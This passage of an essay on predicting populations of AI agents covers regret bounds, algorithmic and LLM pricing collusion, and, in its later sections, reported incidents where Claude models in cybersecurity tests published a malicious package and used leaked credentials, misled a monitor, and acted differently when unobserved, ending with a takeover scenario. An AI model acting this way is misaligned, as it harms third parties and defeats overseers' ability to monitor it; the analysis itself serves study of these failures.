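The companies and people who use a model can also change how it behaves. In the shopping study, a 10% price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by about 18% under the ordinary prompt. With instructions to prioritize price, the same cut raised the odds by 165%. An economist would have to measure the agents' price sensitivity again if a popular shopping app rewrote its prompt. But telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore a product's position on the page did not significantly change their position bias.

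Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows that testing a model in only one setting can miss a change in its behavior. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked questions that tested for traits such as self-interest. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

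Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save time and money. A population of agents could therefore start behaving differently even though the underlying model stayed the same, and tests with reasoning on would have given no warning. Measurements of the model's internal activity had shown the change all along, while its ordinary behavior had not, although testing with reasoning both on and off would have revealed it too. Kaplan caused the change deliberately, in small models, so the result doesn't show how often routine updates have hidden effects.

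### Does the Lucas critique bite twice?

Brunnermeier argues that the Lucas critique, which concerns relationships that shift when policy does, raises two problems when the components are AI agents. He expects agents to adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, making old relationships less stable. He also thinks economists will lose their usual remedy of building models on stable goals and constraints. An AI agent's goals may be somewhere in its weights, but nobody can yet translate them into terms an economist could use.

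In the imaginary country that raised inflation from 2% to 6%, unemployment fell for several years because people were slow to expect higher inflation. If AI agents set wages and prices and expected 6% as soon as the government announced it, unemployment would stay at 5%. The old trade-off between inflation and unemployment would fail immediately, but an economist could easily predict the result because everyone's expectations would be correct. Fast adaptation is a greater problem when nobody knows how the agents will adapt.

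Brunnermeier offers no measurements of how fast agents adapt to policy, and he describes this part of his paper as exploratory. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that AI-written trading programs in prediction markets make profitable opportunities disappear as quickly as they emerge. If that is true, it supports the claim about how fast agents adapt, but traders chasing profits are a special case.

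There is better evidence that others will adapt to the agents. In the shopping study, the researchers gave an AI seller its competitors' sales figures and asked it to rewrite its product's title. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. For one mousepad, the share rose by 21.8% when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but by a statistically insignificant 2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. Once sellers learned to do this, a previously accurate demand curve would become less accurate, and the errors would depend on which model the buyers used.

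Brunnermeier's point about hidden goals is easier to support. Someone who knows that a household spends 90% of its lasting income can predict how it will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Asking an AI agent about its goals doesn't reliably provide equivalent knowledge, because its answer comes from the same opaque process as its other behavior. Observing the agent may not provide it either, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

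AI agents may still have some stable goals. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If that result holds up, economists could estimate an agent's goals from its choices, as they do with people, without reading its weights. But Hadfield and Koh also cite researchers who question whether these preferences are stable.

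Even complete knowledge of the individual algorithms may not be enough to forecast the behavior of the whole system. On the Atlanta Fed panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described experiments in which simple learning algorithms set the price of an asset. He and his colleagues could easily describe what each algorithm did, but found it very difficult to predict or explain how the algorithms would behave.

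### People are opaque too

Rajan asks whether humans are any easier to explain than AI, or any more reliable in pursuing goals that others set for them. Banks already deal with borrowers and traders whose reasoning they can't inspect. He lists the protections they use, including capital (a bank's own money, which absorbs losses), collateral, supervision, and limits on position size and borrowing.

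A lender that holds $120 of bonds against a $100 loan doesn't need to know why the borrower trades as it does. If the borrower fails, the lender sells the bonds. The same protection would work if the borrower were an AI agent. Collateral reduces the need for a theory of how borrowers behave, individually or as a population.

But collateral protects lenders less when many borrowers fail at once. If thousands of agents sell the same bonds and their price falls by 25%, the $120 of collateral is worth only $90. Rajan's example of correlated behavior is portfolio insurance, which many funds were using in 1987. The strategy required them to sell as prices fell, so each fund's attempt to protect itself added to the pressure on the others. Rajan's argument answers the concern that nobody can explain an individual agent, but it works only if the agents' actions are not too highly correlated. He recommends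 diverse participants, and Brunnermeier suggests that regulators could require different kinds of trading AI.

### Asking the same agent ten thousand times

Researchers can measure an AI agent's behavior much more precisely than a trader's or a patient's, because they can repeat a question to the agent as often as they like. If an agent's answer is yes half the time, 200 queries typically give an estimate within 3.5 percentage points of that rate, and 10,000 give one within half a point.

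Researchers can also isolate the effect of each factor. The shopping study did this by randomly changing prices, ratings, labels and positions across about 4,000 trials per model. Economists can rarely change prices at random for a whole market. Kaplan's method adds a check that is difficult to do with people. He compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is only noise, and can then reliably detect real shifts of a few percentage points.

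Before announcing a policy, a central bank could present it to thousands of copies of the models that traders use and record how the copies respond. This would partly answer the Lucas critique. Brunnermeier accepts that such studies of inputs and outputs remain possible, along with stress tests across different systems and versions, but he rejects the assumption that a model fitted under one policy will hold under another. Testing the new policy directly avoids that assumption, at least for the agents' first reactions.

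But the central bank would need access to the right agents, and traders may keep their prompts, data and specially trained models secret. Even the public versions of a product can differ. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o directed users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as it did through the API, which most researchers use. The measurements also go out of date. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries to describe how one small model responds to a single political post, and they would have to recheck those results after every update.

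## Which aggregate results hold for any algorithm, and which depend on its design?

Some aggregate results can still hold after a model update because they require only one property, which very different algorithms can share. Becker's demand curve, for example, slopes down for any buyers whose average budget share doesn't depend on the price. Computer scientists have proved similar results for agents that learn, usually by assuming low regret.

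### Regret

Regret measures how much better an agent would have done by sticking to one action throughout. Suppose a navigation agent picks one of two roads every morning, and its trips average 50 minutes over 100 days. If the highway would have averaged 45 minutes on those same days, the agent's regret is 5 minutes a day. In general, if agent i's cost Cᵢ depends on its own action aᵢ and on everyone else's actions a₋ᵢ, its regret after T rounds is

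(1/T) [Σ Cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − minₐ Σ Cᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)],

where both sums run over the T rounds. The formula leaves the other agents' actions as they were, even if they would have responded to a change.

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the other players do. Some of these algorithms need only a record of their own results.

The frequencies with which agents play each combination of actions form a probability distribution. If every agent has no regret, none could have done better against this distribution by committing to a single action in advance. Economists call a distribution with this property a coarse correlated equilibrium, so play by no-regret learners approaches the set of such equilibria almost by definition. It doesn't have to approach any particular one, and the agents may keep changing their actions indefinitely.

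*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example, restated here with trucks. Every morning, four trucks choose among six loading docks, numbered 0 to 5, and a truck's wait in hours equals the number of trucks at its dock. If each truck has its own dock, they all wait one hour. But suppose they use docks 0, 2 and 4 one day and docks 1, 3 and 5 the next. Each day, two trucks share a dock and the other two have their own, and the trucks rotate evenly through all such arrangements. The average wait is then 1.5 hours. A truck that always used the same dock would also average 1.5 hours, because it would wait one hour on half the days and an average of two hours on the others. The trucks' choices therefore meet the no-regret condition, although the average wait is 50% longer than necessary.

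### A limit on wasted time

Roughgarden's "smoothness" argument limits how bad such outcomes can get. Let C(a) be the total cost of a combination of actions a, and let a* be the combination with the lowest total cost. Each agent would have some cost if it alone switched from its action in a to its action in a*. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if these costs add up to at most λC(a*) + μC(a) for every a.

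Agents with no regret pay no more on average than they would have paid by switching. If C̄ is their average total cost, then

C̄ ≤ λC(a*) + μC̄, and so C̄ ≤ λC(a*) / (1 − μ).

The agents don't need to know the best plan, because having no regret means that no fixed action, including the one the plan assigns to them, would have served them better.

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) illustrates the loss from selfish choices with a two-road network named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose 10,000 commuters can take an old road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a highway, which takes 60x minutes when a share x of them use it. The highway is never slower, so commuters with no regret end up there, and everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. If half took the old road, their trips would still take 60 minutes, but the other half's would take only 30. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest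 possible. Selfish choices therefore make the average trip 60/45 = 4/3 times as long as it needs to be.

No network of roads with linear delays can do worse than 4/3. Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes when a share x of commuters use it, and the best plan would put a share y there. Commuters who switched to the plan without changing the traffic would contribute (ax + b)y on this road. Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4, and therefore

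(ax + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + ¼(ax + b)x.

Adding this up over all the roads gives λ = 1 and μ = ¼, and 1/(1 − ¼) = 4/3. *Learning in Games* (2016) lists these values along with others for auctions. For example, when the highest bidder wins one item and pays their own bid, bidders with no regret achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible value.

The traffic limit applies to navigation agents of any design. It also holds approximately if regret is merely small. An average regret of 3 minutes a day would raise the limit in the two-road example from 60 minutes to 64.

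The result does require some knowledge of the roads. If the highway's delay rose with the tenth power of x, the average trip would be 3.5 times as long as necessary, and steeper curves can make this ratio arbitrarily large. Each commuter must also be too small to affect the delay alone. With a few large players and linear delays, the ratio is at most 5/2. Roughgarden describes a network where four players all take two-step routes, with a total delay of 10, and none gains by switching alone, although the total would be only 4 if they all took direct routes.

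### What the limit leaves open

The trucks can have no regret with an average wait of either 1 hour or 1.5 hours, so a dispatcher who knows only that they have no regret can't tell which wait to expect. The general limit for a few large players is 2.5.

A limit on total welfare also doesn't determine how much each participant gets. As with the zero-intelligence traders, a market can reach the maximum total at many different prices, including prices close to the most customers are willing to pay.

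Mean-field games can predict a specific outcome, but they need stronger assumptions. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and separately Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed this theory in the mid-2000s. It assumes that each player is too small to affect the population and optimizes a known objective. For example, commuters might choose when to leave home, weighing time in traffic against arriving late. One equation works backward from the end of the morning to find a commuter's best plan, given the traffic the commuter expects. Another works forward to find the traffic that results if everyone follows such a plan. In equilibrium, the actual traffic matches what commuters expected. Any algorithm that finds the best plan leads to the same kind of equilibrium, so it doesn't matter how the algorithm works. But the theory doesn't apply to a ride-hailing company that controls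 a third of the cars, or to agents whose objectives nobody can state.

### Which kind of regret keeps prices low?

Pricing is a hard test for results of this kind because it often involves a few large sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers of an identical product whose customers all buy from the cheaper one. Textbook competition should drive the price down almost to cost. But this isn't guaranteed even if both sellers' algorithms have no regret in the ordinary sense, because some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices.

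A stricter property, having no swap regret, does guarantee it. An agent has swap regret if it would have done better by replacing every use of one action with another, for example by charging $8 whenever it charged $9. The trucks had swap regret, because a truck that always moved on to the next dock would have found it empty. According to a proof that Bichler and colleagues cite, two sellers with no swap regret end up earning almost nothing, at most the profit from one step on the list of possible prices.

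Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 ways, including each with a copy of itself. After 10 million rounds, prices were near cost in 25 of the pairings. The clearest exception was UCB playing against itself, which kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the maximum. UCB guarantees low regret when its results are random draws from a fixed distribution, but a competitor that is also learning doesn't produce such results. Someone who knew only that UCB was a "no-regret algorithm" could therefore have predicted the wrong price.

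Even correct long-run predictions can take a long time to come true. The prices set by programs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle near cost, which is more than a year if prices change every minute.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price should be in each situation. After every round, the program updates the entry Q for the price it charged:

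new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so with 15 possible prices the table had 3,375 entries. The programs at first chose prices at random, then did so less and less often.

Profits reached 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Each program's strategy was usually close to a best response to the other's. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, profits fell to 16% of the way to the monopoly level, as we would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high.

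These programs would have high regret because the formula leaves out punishment by rivals. If a rival's prices had stayed high, undercutting them would have been more profitable every time. High regret can therefore be a sign that an agent foresees how others will react, so we can't assume that smarter agents will have less of it.

### One change to the learning rule

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found high prices even among programs that couldn't punish a rival for undercutting, because they had no memory of past prices and were designed to maximize only current profit. Two sellers had costs of 2 per unit and could charge up to 10. Customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices matched. The study changed only how the programs updated their estimates, and ran each version 100 times.

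| After each round, the program updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Every price, by calculating what it would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices too, but knowing only that higher prices never sell more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

All the programs started with estimates that were far too high, so nearly every price they tried earned less than estimated. A program using the first rule then lowered its estimate for that price and tried another. This continued until both sellers happened to charge the same price and half the market earned each of them more than its estimate for any other price. Sharing the market earns each seller 3.5 at a price of 9 but only 0.5 at a price of 3, so the search was much more likely to stop at a high price.

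Two sellers that have stopped at a price of 8.34 earn 3.17 each per round. Either could earn about 6.24 by charging one step less, so each has a regret of about 3 per round. Neither lowers its price because its estimate of what it would earn at the lower price is too low, having been formed when its rival was charging even less. The second rule corrects such estimates every round, and it reached the competitive price in about 105 rounds.

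Asker and colleagues conclude that judging how algorithmic pricing affects competition requires knowing how the algorithms learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the key factor is how the programs explore. They argue that Asker and colleagues' programs moved mechanically from one disappointing price to the next, whereas programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, with punishments. Both sides agree that design matters. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin that attributes high prices to too little exploration and finds that forcing programs to explore lowers them. But in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively. A regulator who required more exploration might therefore help customers in Abada and Lambin's setting but do little for them in Calvano and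 colleagues' setting.

### Are these markets too artificial?

The usual objections to this research are that the programs learn too slowly and the markets are too simple. Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting, or about 19 months at one new price per minute. They started raising prices well before that, and a company could train its program in advance. But what a program learned with one rival transferred poorly to another. When the researchers paired programs that had been trained separately, profits fell from 85% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 20%. Profits then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

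More realistic markets weakened collusion without eliminating it. When a competitor entered and left at random, profits fell to less than 60% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies test nearly identical agents against each other, while real companies use different models, prompts, data and update schedules.

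There is also some evidence from a real market. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Stephanie Assad and colleagues on German gas stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms around 2017. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. This is what we would expect if the algorithms reduced competition. But the stations didn't disclose what software they used, so the researchers had to infer which ones had adopted it from changes in their pricing.

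### Language models as sellers

Language models largely remove the objection about speed. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and that small changes in the prompt's wording could substantially alter the result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether modern AI systems, which avoid Q-learning's long training and its vulnerability to exploitation by competitors, would still collude.

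Bichler and colleagues reproduced the high prices, then changed what the agents saw and did. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high when they played each other, even when all customers bought from the cheaper seller. Every 25 rounds, other agents used a summary of their own profits to set the probability of charging each price. When these agents played each other, prices fell almost to cost.

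The information agents received affected prices more than the form of their decisions. Letting the first kind of agent choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history lowered the agents' prices more than any other single change. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the agents' written notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when the history was summarized and the rival's prices were hidden. The researchers ran each version only five times, and results varied widely, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

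The opponent's design also mattered. The agents that chose probabilities earned 71–72% of the total profit against four standard learning programs over 2,000 rounds. They undercut rivals that were still learning, so customers paid less. But when a high-price agent competed against a program that could calculate what every price would have earned, the program priced just below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped pricing high and prices collapsed. Measuring how a language model prices against its own copies would not have predicted either result.

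### Traders who stop experimenting

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar dependence on design in simulated financial markets. Their trading programs had private information about an asset's value. Trading aggressively on it moved the price and reduced everyone's profit, so the programs earned more as a group if they all held back. According to Hadfield and Koh, the programs learned to hold back even though they couldn't observe each other's trades directly.

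One cause was a learning error. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $10 on average, but bad luck sometimes turns it into a $40 loss. A program that takes such a loss early may lower its estimate of what aggressive trading earns and rarely try it again, so the estimate stays too low. If all the programs make this mistake, they trade cautiously and profit from one another's caution. Anyone who assumed that competing traders would exploit every opportunity would overestimate how much of their information reaches the price.

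### Learning that never settles

The results so far describe where learning settles, but it may never settle. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer generated two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs. The players kept a score for every move, favored moves with high scores and gradually forgot old results.

Galla and Farmer found three kinds of behavior. Players with short memories converged to a single outcome. Players with long memories and mostly shared interests could settle on any of a huge number of outcomes, depending on where they started. When players had long memories and opposed interests, play often became chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start led to a completely different course later. Their payoffs then alternated between calm periods and bursts of rapid change, much as financial markets do.

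As in the minority game, an aggregate theory can still predict what kind of behavior to expect from a few numbers, here mainly how quickly players forget and how far their interests conflict. But how quickly players forget is a property of the algorithm, so an outsider who could see only the payoffs couldn't make this prediction. Roughgarden's limit would apply even to chaotic play, provided the game is smooth and the players have no regret, but players who forget old results can't guarantee that they will have no regret.

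### Accurate forecasts, untried options

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a model in which AI agents run every firm in an industry. Each agent chooses from a catalog of business models, which may contain trillions of options, and predicts the results of each. It then observes the results of the one it chose, but never learns what the others would have earned.

The industry converges to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent makes the choice it predicts is best and its predictions about what will happen are nearly perfect. Its predictions about options it hasn't tried can still be badly wrong. Suppose a software company's agent expects subscriptions to earn $1 million a year and one-time sales to earn $800,000. Subscriptions do earn $1 million, so the agent keeps choosing them and never discovers that one-time sales would have earned $2 million.

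This result is fairly general because it covers any agents that choose and learn in this way, however much data or computing power they have. But like the traffic limit, it doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Firms may earn high profits or get stuck with poor strategies. A manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalog, but has little reason to do so if profits are already high.

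An agent's forecasting record is also a poor substitute for its regret. In the model, the software company forecasts correctly every year but has a regret of $1 million a year.

### Can an outsider check?

We should check whether the agents have low regret before trusting a welfare bound like Roughgarden's. Predicting low prices requires low swap regret, which is a stricter condition, and a mean-field game requires small players with known objectives.

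An outsider can sometimes measure regret without seeing any code. For a navigation agent, the outsider needs only the routes it took and the travel times on all roads. For a seller, the outsider needs to know its costs and how much it would have sold at other prices. Costs are usually private, and sales at other prices are hard to estimate if the seller rarely changes its prices.

If regret is high, the records may not show why. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts, and Asker and colleagues' programs did so by failing to correct old estimates. One way to tell these two causes apart is to cut one program's price in a simulation and see whether the other retaliates. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators could subpoena pricing programs and test them like this, which they can't do with human managers. For language models, Bichler and colleagues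 warn that examining the model and its prompt isn't enough, because prices also depend on the information the agent receives. Brunnermeier proposes holding companies liable for the outcome, since AI traders that collude may leave no messages or intent for a court to find.

Low regret in past records doesn't guarantee low regret against new opponents. A proof about the algorithm can provide that guarantee, but language-model agents have no such proof. Bichler and colleagues built a simple program that closely imitated their probability-choosing agents, and found that certain sequences of rival prices could keep the program's regret from ever shrinking. The agents themselves had done well against every standard program in the main comparison, so an auditor who saw only those records would have had no warning.

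## What does a good aggregate theory leave unexplained?

An aggregate theory could predict prices and sales correctly every week and still miss that one agent was about to break into a company's computers. It could also predict that prices will rise without showing which program to change. People also want a theory of AI populations to help them explain and repair individual failures, which takes more than accurate forecasts.

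### A break-in by one agent

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of text hidden in a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside company, left a connection open.

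In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The model spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions trying to publish a malicious package under that name, including looking for an email address and phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

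Trading programs reacted to one another in the flash crash, but a single copy of a model worked alone in each of these incidents. A theory of averages is almost certain to miss such an event, because averaging works by making each component's effect on the total negligible. For example, if one of the 10,000 shopping agents broke into a bank instead of shopping, demand for headphones would fall by at most one pair.

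### Estimating risk like an insurer

An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. The same method might work for AI agents. If a million agents each had a 1-in-10-million chance per day of causing $10 million in damage, they would cause an average of one such incident every ten days, and an insurer could cover the expected losses by charging $1 per agent per day.

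This is also an aggregate theory, and it could be accurate without explaining any single incident. In general, the expected number of incidents is

E = Σ nₛ pₛ,

where nₛ is the number of times that agents face situation s, and pₛ is the probability of an incident each time.

The estimate depends heavily on how the insurer defines the situations. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million transcripts. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It uncovered the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or one in 23,500. Anthropic later simulated a similar test that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.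 An insurer who applied the first rate to the simulated test would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 50 million.

The 82% is probably too high for any natural setting, because the program that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic also doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, which an insurer would need to know. A situation nobody has thought of adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

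Four incidents are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 1 to 10. They probably weren't independent, since the same outside company built all four tests.

The rates also differ between models. In the simulated test, Claude Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs, less than half as often as Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An insurer who priced coverage for Mythos 5 using results from Opus 4.8 would have charged far too little. To avoid this error, the insurer would need to test each new model's behavior, but wouldn't need to explain why the models differ.

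### Which program should someone fix?

Even if insurance pays for damage, someone still has to prevent it from happening again. Suppose an aggregate theory correctly predicts that the price of a product will rise from $6 to $10. Two programs sell the product, and customers buy from the cheaper one, so replacing either program with a competitive one would bring the price back to $6. If we measure each program's responsibility by how much the price would fall if it were replaced, each is responsible for the whole $4 increase, and their combined responsibility is $8, twice the actual increase.

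The same test can also imply that nobody is responsible. If 80 out of 100 trading programs sell a bond, and 50 sellers are enough to make its price crash, stopping any one program would not prevent the crash. Even a theory that predicted both price changes perfectly would not show who was to blame for either.

Lawmakers could settle who pays by making every company liable for the damage its agents cause. Courts would then need records of who ran which agent, but they wouldn't need a theory of how the agents work. Fixing the agents is harder, because similar failures can need different fixes.

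Anthropic investigated three of its incidents in depth. Researchers used a method they call resampling, in which they restarted a model partway through the record of an incident, changed something it had just read, and counted how often it still took the harmful action.

| Model | What it did | Effect of changing what it read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed |
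| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | When the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, it always quit soon after the target shut down |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Hints that the internet was real had little effect, but an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package as planned |

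The hints made Mythos 5 much more likely to note, just before it committed to its plan, that the internet might be real. It did so in about 11% of runs without the hints and 88% with them. But the share of runs in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45%.

The model stopped 90% of the time right after a reminder of which systems were off limits, but only 40% of the time three turns later. A warning at the start of a run that lasts for hours might therefore have little effect.

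Anthropic believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented every incident across all four models. Like the limit on traffic delays, this remedy doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. But many agents need internet access to be useful, so isolation can't be the general solution.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training. It found no single cause, but one decision probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of the model, and only one practiced on deliberately impossible tasks, where it earned a reward for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. It now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

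Researchers later gave more of this kind of practice to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. They then scored, from 1 to 10, how far its reasoning twisted the evidence to justify continuing. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The researchers could not have identified this remedy from a count of break-ins.

### Behavior and internals

The evidence for these repairs came from measuring behavior, which means giving a model inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers used the same method to obtain the response functions of agents that follow a majority or share political posts. Explaining a model's internals means finding out what happens in the network between input and output. Anthropic tried both approaches on the Mythos 5 incident, so we can compare what each added.

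The main question was whether Claude had made an honest mistake. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. When Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it largely accepted that explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

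Behavioral tests did much to change its view. When researchers showed the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize the signs but interpreted them differently during the task. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%, when a question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

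The researchers then used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the translation indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's translations are sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

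A model's internals could be more useful for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads internal activity might do better still, because it could detect a harmful plan before the model acts.

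Behavior tests are therefore enough for several tasks that an aggregate theory leaves open. They can show how often a known situation leads to harm, how a new model differs from an old one, and which changes stop a known failure. They are less reliable for situations that nobody has tried, or for models that behave well only because they recognize a test. Explaining a model's internals would be most valuable in those cases, but current tools can't do this dependably.

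### Where should researchers look?

*Machine Behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, proposed that scientists should study machines somewhat as biologists study animals. It distinguished three scales: individual machines, groups of machines, and mixed systems in which people and machines influence each other. It also adapted four questions that the zoologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animals, which are what triggers a behavior, how it developed, what function it serves, and how it spread.

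Resampling Mythos 5 helped show what triggered the behavior, and comparing versions with different training helped show how it developed. The behavior spread partly because employees' preference for a more usable model influenced which version the company released. These explanations require little knowledge of the network's internals, but much more than an average over many agents.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by reverse-engineering their parts. They argued that a large model may be too complex to explain accurately in an account short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

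This resembles the argument for aggregate theories, but here the components are the neurons of one network. Someone who took their advice would still be studying individual agents, only in less detail, so their argument doesn't support studying a population of agents without examining any of its members.

Two leading companies have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. The team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity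 and investigating the causes of incidents.

The team has changed its method but still looks inside models. One of Lindsey's reasons for looking inside is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. If that continues, behavior and written explanations will reveal less, and tools that read internal activity will matter more.

Other researchers are more optimistic about detailed explanations. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), notes that interpretability research's successes are growing quickly even though outsiders often dismiss the field. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in each neuron. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were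 after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

If Cammarata is right, mechanistic work on individual agents could take much less effort. But knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to predict what the network will do, just as knowing every shopping agent's price limit isn't enough to predict sales if the agents copy one another.

Michael Jordan would start with the whole system, including the people in it and their incentives. His economic approach suits problems such as the phantom restaurant bookings, where each agent serves its own user and the reservation system's rules produce the empty tables. Charging for unused bookings might solve that problem whatever models the agents run on. It is harder to see how changing market incentives would have kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package, since the model was working alone on an assigned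 task.

### Outcomes that don't depend on who acts

Fixing one agent may not help if another would do the same thing. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a social process a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it tends to produce an outcome whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

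Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles, such as producer and consumer, account for these processes better than particular agents do. The idea is an unusually ambitious aggregate theory because it predicts an outcome without specifying who will bring it about or in what order.

Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that automate less fall behind, so automation spreads, and eventually the automated companies can supply one another without relying on any human-run business. People enjoy cheap goods while governments struggle to keep track of what the companies are doing. The companies roughly maximize production. In the end they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

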